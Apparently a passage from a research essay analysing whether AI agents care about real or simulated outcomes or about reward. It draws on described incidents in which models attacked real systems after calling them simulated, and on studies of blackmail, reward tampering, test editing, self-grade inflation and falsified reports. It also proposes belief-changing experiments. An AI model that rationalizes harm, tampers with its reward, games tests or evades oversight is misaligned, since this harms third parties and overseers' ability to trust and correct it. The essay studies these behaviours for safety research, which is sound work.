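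Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident in which nobody had told the model that it was offline. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and the model still took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial period of eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different document, which Anthropic wrote in August.

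### Three readings

Suppose a language model controls the crate robot, and the firm has told it that the warehouse is simulated. A person is standing between the robot and a pallet, and the robot keeps driving. The model may care about real people but believe that nobody is there. It may care only about stacking crates, whether or not the person is real. Or it may have come to believe that the person is simulated because this belief let it keep stacking.

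The four candidate goals describe what an agent tries to achieve, but the same distinctions apply to what it tries to avoid. In the first reading, the robot has a real-only concern about harm, so it disregards harm to simulated people. The second reading fits a shared-kind goal, or a reward goal if the robot expects points either way. The third reading requires two motives. The robot wants to finish the task, which could again come from a shared-kind goal or a reward goal. It also needs an excuse, which could come from a weak real-only concern about harm or from a trained habit of giving an acceptable reason before acting.

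A simple calculation shows how the readings differ. Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to its target being real, B the value it places on finishing the task, and H the loss it would assign to harming a real target. If the attack is certain to finish the task and stopping achieves nothing, the agent should go ahead only when

pH < B.

In the first reading, H is large and the agent goes ahead because p is small, so evidence that the target is real should stop it once p is high enough. In the second, H is zero and p is irrelevant, so such evidence should never stop the agent. In the third, the agent wants to go ahead and settles on a value of p that allows it, so it can be expected to resist such evidence.

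### Resampling from edited transcripts

Anthropic used a method called resampling to test what influenced the models. Researchers cut off the transcript of a run just before an important decision and edit what remains. The model then continues from that point many times. If a continuation takes more than one step, another model makes up the tools' responses. A grader counts how often the model takes the action being studied, and the researchers compare this rate with the rate for the unedited transcript.

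Because only the edit differs, the comparison can show what the edit caused. But the transcript still contains everything the model did before the cut, including its misconduct, so the comparison can't show how the model would behave in a fresh run.

The researchers sampled continuations for Mythos 5 from two points, one when it was only exploring and a later one when it was about to commit to its harmful plan. When they added signs of a real system at the later point, the share of continuations that described the target as possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations with or without those signs. From the earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of continuations, whether the researchers added signs of a real system, signs of a simulated one, or nothing.

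The model may seem indifferent only because it thought the target was unlikely to be real, even when it said the target might be. The added evidence might have raised its estimate of that probability from 1% to 10%, which would not stop an agent that valued the flag at more than a tenth of the harm from attacking a real target. At the end of each continuation, the researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they would or might in 17% of cases with the added evidence and 10% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

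The researchers also tried a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route. In 22% of continuations, it instead looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A completely indifferent agent would have had no reason to stop, so this result is evidence against the pure form of the second reading. The result is consistent with an agent that cares only about real harm, but also with one that was following instructions, since the line implied that the system was outside the exercise. The search for a simulated route might even suggest a goal about simulated outcomes, but a simpler explanation is that the flag had been in the simulated network all along and the prompt had described the whole task as a simulation.

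Another edit added a reminder that only the systems named in Mythos 5's task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. It never stopped without a reminder. A firm concern for other people should not fade within three turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action partly because it has already started.

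Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replayed the UK incident, in which evidence that the target was a real person had not stopped the attacks. They added a section to the model's notes to establish that the targets were real and that it should not attack them, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

### Two models that responded differently

The internal research model had stopped on its own after recognizing a real company, which Anthropic took as an encouraging sign in July. But when the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 130 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If its decisions were closely related, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might have continued indefinitely.

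The researchers then wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves and let the model continue from there.

| Change to the transcript | Share of continuations in which the model backed down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the setting is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the setting is real | 100% |

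The model stopped every time its reasoning included the inserted statement that the target was real. This is the best evidence in the assessment for the first reading. The neutral statement, used as a control, shows that interrupting the model's reasoning had some effect, but far too little to explain the 100% stop rate. However, the inserted words may have worked partly by giving the model a position to stay consistent with, so the result doesn't establish what the model would have done if it had reached the same conclusion itself.

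Other results also suggest that this model was somewhat reluctant to harm real systems. When the researchers changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every continuation within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. When it saw only unmistakable evidence that the systems around it were real, it never attacked them, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated, so it could have made the same mistake again.

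Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked during the attack whether the company was a real business, it said yes in 89% of its answers. It also said in 75% of answers that it had permission to access the company's systems. When the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of continuations in which the model acted against the company fell only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read information. A similar note in the instructions cut the share to zero.

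Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have paid attention to whether it had permission and not to whether the company was real. This fits a goal of finishing the task within the rules, whether its targets are real or simulated, and shows little concern for the company. On average, the model assigned a 25% probability to the company being unrelated to the exercise. By the calculation above, an agent that goes ahead at that probability must count harm to an unrelated company as less than four times as important as finding the flag. The model probably made no such comparison, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had authorized it to attack a real company's system, it always conceded that nobody had.

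### Biased reasoning about what is real

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence it had dismissed. Researchers showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described what it saw as real in only three cases, or about 1% of actions. It treated the outputs as part of a simulation in 72% of actions and did not address the question in the other 27%.

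These figures exaggerate the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore, and they did not know that someone had told the model it was offline. A model that has mostly met simulated systems also has reason to expect another one. If it has encountered 999 simulated systems for each real one, a single observation ten times as likely on a real system should reduce the odds of a simulation from 999 to 1 to about 100 to 1. Three independent observations of that strength would make the odds about even.

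Such expectations could excuse an early mistake, but they can't easily explain how the model's answers changed. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the harmful software around action 1,400, even though the model had seen more evidence by then that the internet was real.

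Part of this decline may come from the model relying on its own earlier conclusions. During long tasks, compaction replaces the full history with a summary. After the second compaction, the share of answers that acknowledged possible real effects rose to about 40%, although the world had not changed.

Questions about its conduct also affected what Mythos 5 said. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the reply as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. At that probability, an agent that cared about real harm should go ahead only if it considered the harm less than twenty times as important as the flag. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less. In 56% of all the cases where it had admitted some risk, it responded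 to this challenge by asserting that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. The third reading predicts this, since the belief changed so that the action could continue.

Järviniemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the UK incident. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the target was a real person. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the target must be part of the exercise. This argument assumes that attacking the target was part of the exercise. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the person was simulated.

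This pattern alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has already concluded that its target is simulated will naturally give reasons. But Mythos 5 also claimed more often that the target was simulated as its attack proceeded, while a second model judged that in 18 of 25 runs, what Mythos 5 saw was evidence against any link between the target and the exercise. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

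The internal research model showed a milder bias. While deliberating about whether its surroundings were real, it read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, whereas a separate copy read 66% of the same evidence that way. Unlike Mythos 5, it always at least partly admitted its bias when researchers pointed it out.

### What training in simulators may have taught

Anthropic found related behavior in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, in which the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by reasoning that a website or application was simulated. In one case, the model used a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was acting in a test environment anyway. The websites were imitations, so the model was right about the environment.

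This kind of training could produce a model that assumes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure. It could also reward a habit of thinking "this is simulated, so it's allowed" before doing whatever finishes the task. In Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, this cognitive pattern would gain influence if the behavior it caused earned reward. The thought would be true in every training episode that strengthened it, so training would not teach the model to check whether it was true. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise suspect that training favored reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the model finish its task.

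Anthropic's measurements offer only limited support for this explanation. On the computer tasks where the excuse was most common, its frequency fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% during Mythos 5's training. It should have risen if reward had consistently strengthened the habit, though the decline may also reflect other things the model learned in the same training.

Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out of its final training a set of tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The company had tried these tasks but dropped them, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The additional tasks taught the model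 when to stop, which seems to have made it less likely to make excuses.

### Evidence from internal activity

A model's internal activity might reveal a belief that the model did not write down. Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes in words a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that something was real, although the model had not written this. Another tool detected representations of words such as "probably" in 11.6% of positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

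Anthropic regards these results as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express. The first tool can produce false details, and the second measures only single words. The first tool also described some of the model's answers as building a justification for continuing, but this may just be an accurate description of the text, since the model was arguing that its actions were harmless.

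Even a reliable signal meaning "this is real" would show only that the network could tell real systems from simulated ones, not that the model believed it was attacking a real one or that it cared.

### Believing in a simulation and suspecting a test

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* found what looks like the opposite relationship between belief and behavior. Claude Opus 4 played an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. It learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one version, the researchers told the model to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test.

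The model blackmailed the executive more often when it said the scenario was real. If it cared about the executive only as a real person, we would expect less blackmail in those runs, since a fictional person cannot suffer. The result fits an agent that wants to avoid a real shutdown, or wants to achieve something that a real shutdown would prevent. It also fits an agent that behaves well when it thinks someone is grading it. But the researchers did not assign the beliefs, so some other difference between the runs may have caused both the model's statement and its behavior. For example, a model already absorbed in planning blackmail may have been less likely to question whether the scenario was real.

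The two sets of results can both be true, because an agent could believe both that its situation is simulated and that it is being tested. It might then behave badly if it considers that there is nobody to hurt, or well if it considers that somebody will judge what it does.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which the models could attack outsiders. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, and considered that the exercise might be a test of its alignment in only 2%. Later Claude models attempted it in 1% of runs or fewer, but suspected such a test much more often. Their better behavior could therefore come from greater concern about harm or greater awareness of being judged. GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tools were returning made-up results, and attempted the final stage in 32%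 of runs.

Models' awareness of tests has continued to grow. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found internal signs that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic reports little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

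### Why stated beliefs reveal so little about values

When a model says that its target is simulated and then attacks it, the statement could be an honest mistake, an irrelevant detail or a convenient excuse. The model's reasoning can also mislead people who rely on it. Anthropic tested a monitoring system on Mythos 5's actions during the incident. The system flagged only about 1% of them when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

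The experiments that changed the evidence are more informative and suggest different readings for different models. The research model fits the first reading best, although it judged the evidence with some bias. Opus 4.7 is closest to the second, except that it did respond to rules about permission. Mythos 5 fits a mixture of the second and third. Inconclusive evidence hardly changed its actions, yet it kept producing reasons to think that nobody could be hurt. The experiments did not vary what the models believed about their graders, so they cannot show whether the models wanted the flag itself or the reward for finding it.

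Anthropic's later simulations show how easily an agent that cares only about real outcomes can look like one that calls a situation simulated as an excuse to cause harm. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful Mythos 5 run, the model treated at least part of the situation as unreal. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computer systems as real but described those it dealt with as bots or actors.

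A model that refused to harm anyone it believed was real would produce this pattern, but so would a model that decided its victims were simulated whenever they kept it from getting the flag. The two are especially hard to tell apart in the simulated runs, where the model was right that the victims weren't real.

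## Experiments that can tell the possible objects of a goal apart

Simulator exploits, transfers to real machines and the 2026 break-ins are all consistent with several goals, because the things an agent might have cared about either changed together or did not change at all. To tell two goals apart, experimenters have to change the object of one goal, or the agent's beliefs about that object, and hold everything else fixed. If the agent then acts differently, its goal probably depends on what they changed.

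Changing the referent alone is often not enough to identify the goal. If engineers switched off the score, a crate robot that never observes the score would keep stacking crates regardless of its goal. The agent has to learn of the change and believe it happened, and most of the difficulty in these experiments comes from that requirement.

### Three options for the crate robot

Suppose a more capable crate robot has time for only one more action. It can press a button that awards a point without stacking a crate, stack a simulated crate with scoring turned off, or stack a real crate with scoring turned off. It understands the options, they take equal effort, and its choice has no later consequences.

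| Goal | A point without a crate | A simulated crate without a point | A real crate without a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Chooses this | No value | No value |
| Simulator | No value | Chooses this | No value |
| Shared-kind | No value | As good as the real crate | As good as the simulated crate |
| Real-only | No value | No value | Chooses this |

The condition that nothing further follows keeps a robot with a real-only goal from pressing the button just to get itself installed.

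Real agents make mistakes, so one choice can only shift the probabilities of the possible goals. Suppose the engineers start by giving each goal a probability of 25%. They assume a robot takes the option its goal favors 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time. A robot with a shared-kind goal favors both crates, so it takes each 47.5% of the time.

The robot stacks the real crate. By Bayes' rule, each goal's new probability is its old probability times the chance that it would lead to this choice, divided by the sum of those products for all four goals. For the real-only goal, the product is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. The four products add up to 0.369, so the real-only goal's new probability is 0.225 / 0.369, or about 61%.

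In a second trial, the engineers offer the robot two simulated crates, one real crate or one point. This time it takes the simulated crates.

| Goal | Start | Chance of taking the real crate | After trial 1 | Chance of taking two simulated crates | After trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 25% | 5% | 3.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Simulator | 25% | 5% | 3.4% | 90% | 8.7% |
| Shared-kind | 25% | 47.5% | 32.2% | 90% | 82.2% |
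| Real-only | 25% | 90% | 61.0% | 5% | 8.7% |

The second trial reverses the conclusion because it varies the number of crates, which matters to a robot with a shared-kind goal but not to one that gives simulated crates no value. The engineers would have learned less from repeating the first trial, because a robot with a shared-kind goal might always break the tie by taking the nearest crate. Ten identical choices would then provide little more evidence than one.

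The calculation also assumes that the robot understood its options. If there is a 50% chance that it did not, and a confused robot picks at random, the first choice raises the probability of the real-only goal to only 44%.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed such confusion in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where they had language models play small grid games in text form. One game measures whether an agent lets its operators interrupt it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in this game, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption square, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. When it walked onto the square and the game shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked up the item.

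### Agents that can reach their own reward

Most simulators keep the reward computation out of the agent's reach, so researchers who want to separate reward from the task have to let the agent influence that computation. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) does this by tying the reward to physical objects inside the simulated world. Two blocks stand in a room, and the agent's reward is the difference between their positions along one axis. The task is to collect apples, which the researchers count separately.

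A standard reinforcement-learning agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent chose each action based on an adviser's immediate rating of it. This agent mostly gathered apples, but picked up a block whenever it was close enough to one that doing so would change the rating at once.

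The first agent's behavior rules out a goal about apples. It doesn't establish a reward goal, because training would have strengthened block-moving even in an agent with no concept of reward. An agent that wanted the blocks far apart would have done the same. The agent receives the block reading as part of its observations, so researchers could test for a reward goal by storing the reward in another object after training. An agent with a reward goal should lose interest in the blocks once it noticed the change.

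Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, separated reward from the task in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarized news articles. The study had three conditions:

- In the Control condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward.
- In the Honest condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
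- In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. When Llama summarized articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by 0.55 in the Honest condition, so a good part of the excess was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn both to do the task and to cheat on the grade.

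This is wireheading, but this training would strengthen a habit of writing high grades whether or not the model had a goal. The researchers could tell the trained models that the grades they write no longer count and check whether those grades fall.

An older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024), tested whether cheating on easy tasks would lead a model to tamper with its reward. The researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering users about politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to a mock-up of its own training code, which it had not encountered in training. In 32,768 trials, it rewrote the function that computed its reward 45 times, and in 7 of those cases it also altered the tests that would have revealed the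 change. A model that had not been trained to cheat never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the series of tasks was artificial, and that neither retraining the model to stop cheating nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering. The tampering rate of 0.14% is low for a model that supposedly values reward, since an agent that wanted reward above all else and could see the function that set it should have tampered in nearly every trial. The experiment also did not make the model choose between rewriting the function and doing what the user had asked, since it could do both.

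### Turner's criteria and honest tests

Turner's prediction that standard training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer comes with criteria that others can check. To refute it, someone would have to publish a credible demonstration of a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without more reward, the system takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
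- This tendency comes from standard training, not from instructions to maximize reward or from examples of models doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Specification gaming does not count.

A second prediction is harder to refute, because the result would also have to hold in a model trained on no text about AI, persist after the removal of stereotypes about misbehaving AI, or come with a credible analysis tracing it to reinforcement learning alone.

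None of the experiments above meets the first set of conditions. The *REALab* agent and the self-grading models practiced interfering with their reward during training, so neither had to extend a preference for reward to a new choice. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* faced a new situation, but it tampered far too rarely to meet the conditions. The criteria would also miss weaker reward goals, such as one that overrides other goals in half of all tasks, and reward goals in models that expect to be caught.

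Mallen proposes another test, the "honest test", in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. As with Mallen and Shlegeris's offers of reward for harmful behavior, a reward-seeker should accept and an influence-seeker should decline.

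However, the AI may not believe the offer. The developers might interrupt it as soon as it does something undesirable and train it not to do so again. Suppose the crate robot expects 0.9 points from honest stacking. It expects 1 point from the container if the offer is genuine and none if it is a trick. It should accept only if it is more than 90% sure that the offer is genuine. A robot with a pure reward goal and 80% confidence in its developers would turn the offer down and look well behaved.

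Mallen suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train the AI to trust them, but warns that both may fail. Training the AI to pass the test would make matters worse, because it might learn only to disbelieve the offer.

The same problem would affect any attempt to tell the crate robot in a prompt which crates are real.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A way around this is to change what the model believes before the test begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used this approach to look for reward-seekers. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behavior.

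To change those beliefs, they continue training a model on documents written by another language model, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They use about 4,600 documents for each belief, including memos, news articles and style guides, all written as if the belief were true. The documents describe what graders and other parties prefer, but never how AI models behave, because a model might copy behavior it had read about.

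The researchers first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time, but this failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's preference may do so only because it inferred that users share it.

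Their solution was to put two parties in conflict. They make two copies of the same model. One learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is the gap

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where R is the share of answers with feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A general fondness for comprehensions raises both rates and so largely cancels out. A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers mostly convert each rate R to its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting.

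They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps for each version pointed to the party it had been trained to please. For example, when the grader-pleasing version had to choose between the grader and users, how often it used comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies.

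The check was less successful on three other sets of tasks, where the version meant to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers mainly blame that version rather than the check, because gpt-oss-120b favored the grader before training and the training did move it toward users. They also acknowledge that all three versions may have learned only surface patterns, so the method's success with them does not guarantee that it would detect a deeply held goal.

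### Promises, graders and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of parties and the two directions of each conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gaps changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the late checkpoint had not just become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

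Style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one task, a model can finish its coding assignment only by using a certain tool, but a supervisor grants the rights the model needs only if it promises never to use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
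|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced the same pattern. In some cases the late checkpoint recalled both parties' wishes in its reasoning and then did what it thought the grader wanted.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behavior. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot, as one would expect if the model already assumed that graders reward completion. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set, probably because both sets discuss honesty at length.

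The method also detected a change in models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. With that training, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi did.

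Later checkpoints recall the documents more often, which could be an alternative explanation for the o3 results. On ten of the task sets, the share of the longest chains of reasoning that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11% over training. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But on those ten sets, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the comparison relies on few cases.

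Højmark and colleagues also tried the easier method of stating the conflict in the prompt. Some models recognized this as a test. One sided with users because graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users. By this measure, the late o3 checkpoint seemed no more reward-seeking than the early one.

The documents avoid presenting the model with such a conflict. A scan of about 80,000 answers found only one that raised the possibility that what the model had learned about graders might be misleading. But a scan can find only written doubts, and the researchers are unsure whether the method will work on future models that might notice the change to their beliefs.

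The results also may not generalize, because the o3 evidence comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

The study also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as being deployed. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to reward, as we would expect if its goal were reward. They provide no evidence about whether the model distinguishes simulated outcomes from real ones, because no version of the documents changed its beliefs about which outcomes were simulated and which were real.

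### The missing experiment in a small agent

Nobody appears to have applied the method to beliefs about which outcomes are simulated while holding reward equal. Such an experiment would need two parts, because agents whose training is fully known are too simple to have these beliefs, and agents that may have these beliefs were trained on more text than anyone can examine.

For the small agent, researchers could build a computer-generated warehouse containing a screen that shows a second warehouse. The outer warehouse would stand in for reality. In training, the agent would control only the crates on the screen and earn a point for each one that reached a pallet. As in *REALab*, the score would be an object in the outer warehouse, such as a dial, but the agent could not reach it.

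The researchers would then stop all rewards and let the agent move around the outer warehouse, where it could push an outer crate onto a pallet, stack another on-screen crate or turn the dial. A planning agent would suit this test best, because its world model could learn how all three actions work from unrewarded random movements, without the agent learning to value any of them. Its choice would then depend on how its reward predictor, which had learned only from the screen, generalized to the other two actions.

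The test would need many agents because preferences can vary with the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained maze agents that preferred different colors depending only on the seed, and when they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, some had preferences that no other agent in the group shared. They also found that an agent heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching one object first 80% of the time as a full preference. The warehouse test would need a similar baseline. It should also swap the colors of the outer and screen crates in half of the runs, so that a preference for a color is not mistaken for a preference for reality.

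Before testing an agent whose goal is unknown, the researchers should run the test on agents they have trained with reward for outer crates only, screen crates only, both kinds, or the dial. If the test couldn't identify those goals, its results for other agents would be weak evidence of their goals.

Even a clear result would show only which features the small agent's goal follows. The agent would not know that one warehouse is more real than the other, so its choice would not show what an agent would prefer once it understood the difference.

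### The missing experiment in a language model

To test a language model, researchers could invent two warehouse control systems, Alder and Birch. One copy of the model would learn from documents in which Alder moves real crates and Birch runs the simulator from the model's own training. The other copy would learn the reverse. In both sets of documents, a crate would earn the same score with either system. Each copy would then have time to stack a crate with only one of the systems. If the first copy chose Alder 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in favor of real crates would be 40 points.

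A gap of zero would fit either a reward goal or a shared-kind goal, since neither favors real crates when the reward is equal. Two further comparisons would separate the two goals. The first would make both sites simulated and change which one earns reward. The second would keep the reward equal and offer two crates at the simulated site and one at the real site.

| Goal | Real or simulated crate, equal reward | Rewarded or unrewarded crate, both simulated | Two simulated crates or one real crate, equal reward |
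|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No preference | Rewarded | No preference |
| Simulator | Simulated | No preference | Two simulated |
| Shared-kind | No preference | No preference | Two simulated |
| Real-only | Real | No preference | One real |

"Equal reward" must mean that each option earns the same total reward, so two simulated crates together should earn as much as one real crate. A model with no preference in any of the three comparisons would fit none of the goals, probably because the documents had not worked.

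Small gaps between the copies are weak evidence. With 300 answers from each copy and rates near 50%, the gap has a margin of error of about 8 points from chance alone. The rates also varied by 4 to 6 points when Højmark and colleagues repeated one of their fine-tunings five times with partly different documents.

### What could mislead the researchers

A model may believe that only simulated outcomes are graded. If it has a reward goal, it would then choose the simulated site, and the researchers would mistake this for a simulator goal. To prevent this, the documents would have to state the scoring rule for both sites repeatedly, and the researchers would have to confirm that the model had learned it. They should also record separately whether the model treats a site as simulated in its reasoning and whether it suspects a test, as *Trilemma* does. Its coding rules count a hedged suspicion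 if the agent considers it seriously.

A model could also prefer real crates because the user does. People who run a warehouse normally want real crates on pallets, so a model that aims to please them would choose the real site even if it didn't care about crates itself. To avoid this, the documents could describe a firm that needs simulated and real stacking equally, perhaps because it sells both robots and simulators. The researchers could also reverse the firm's preference in another pair of copies to measure how much of the gap depends on what the user wants.

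Stacking either kind of crate could be a means to stacking the other. A model with a real-only goal might stack simulated crates to improve future robots, while one with a simulator goal might stack real crates to keep the firm in business and its simulator running. To prevent this, the documents could specify that the firm deletes all records of the session and never uses them for training.

The most serious problem is whether the model would really hold the new belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating for a higher score, as compatible with good behavior. The model passed their tests of belief, even in a debate. They then used reinforcement learning and let the model learn to cheat. If it had held the belief deeply, learning to cheat should not have made its behavior worse in other ways.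 A prompt with the same message did prevent this wider misalignment, but the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than one that had learned to cheat without them.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but have trouble overriding an old one. This is a reason to use invented names such as Alder and Birch, since a model has no prior beliefs about them. Documents claiming that a familiar test environment is real would have to override what the model already associates with it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that documents implant a belief better when they agree with one another and state it directly, while their realism matters much less and the apparent credibility of their sources makes no difference.

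The model might also play along with a described situation without believing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models readily treat such a description as an instruction to play a role, which is hard to distinguish from a real change of belief. Reading the belief from the model's internal activity would not resolve this, because *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that information can be recoverable from a model's activity even when it does not control what the model does.

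A better check would use decisions that depend on the belief but not on the goal. For example, the researchers could ask the model to schedule repairs after a power cut at both sites. A model that believed Alder was real and Birch was simulated would send someone to Alder to look for fallen crates, but at Birch it would just restart the program. If it treated both sites alike, its choice of where to stack would not be evidence about its goal.

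Finally, a model might recognize the experiment without writing that it had. To study this hidden awareness, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used synthetic documents to train a model to output a set marker. Researchers could run the warehouse test on such a model to see how much hidden awareness changes the results.

The same design could include possible harm if the model were given a security exercise in which one of two networks is real. Unlike in the resampling studies of the 2026 incidents, the model would believe this from the start, so it would have no earlier misconduct to excuse.

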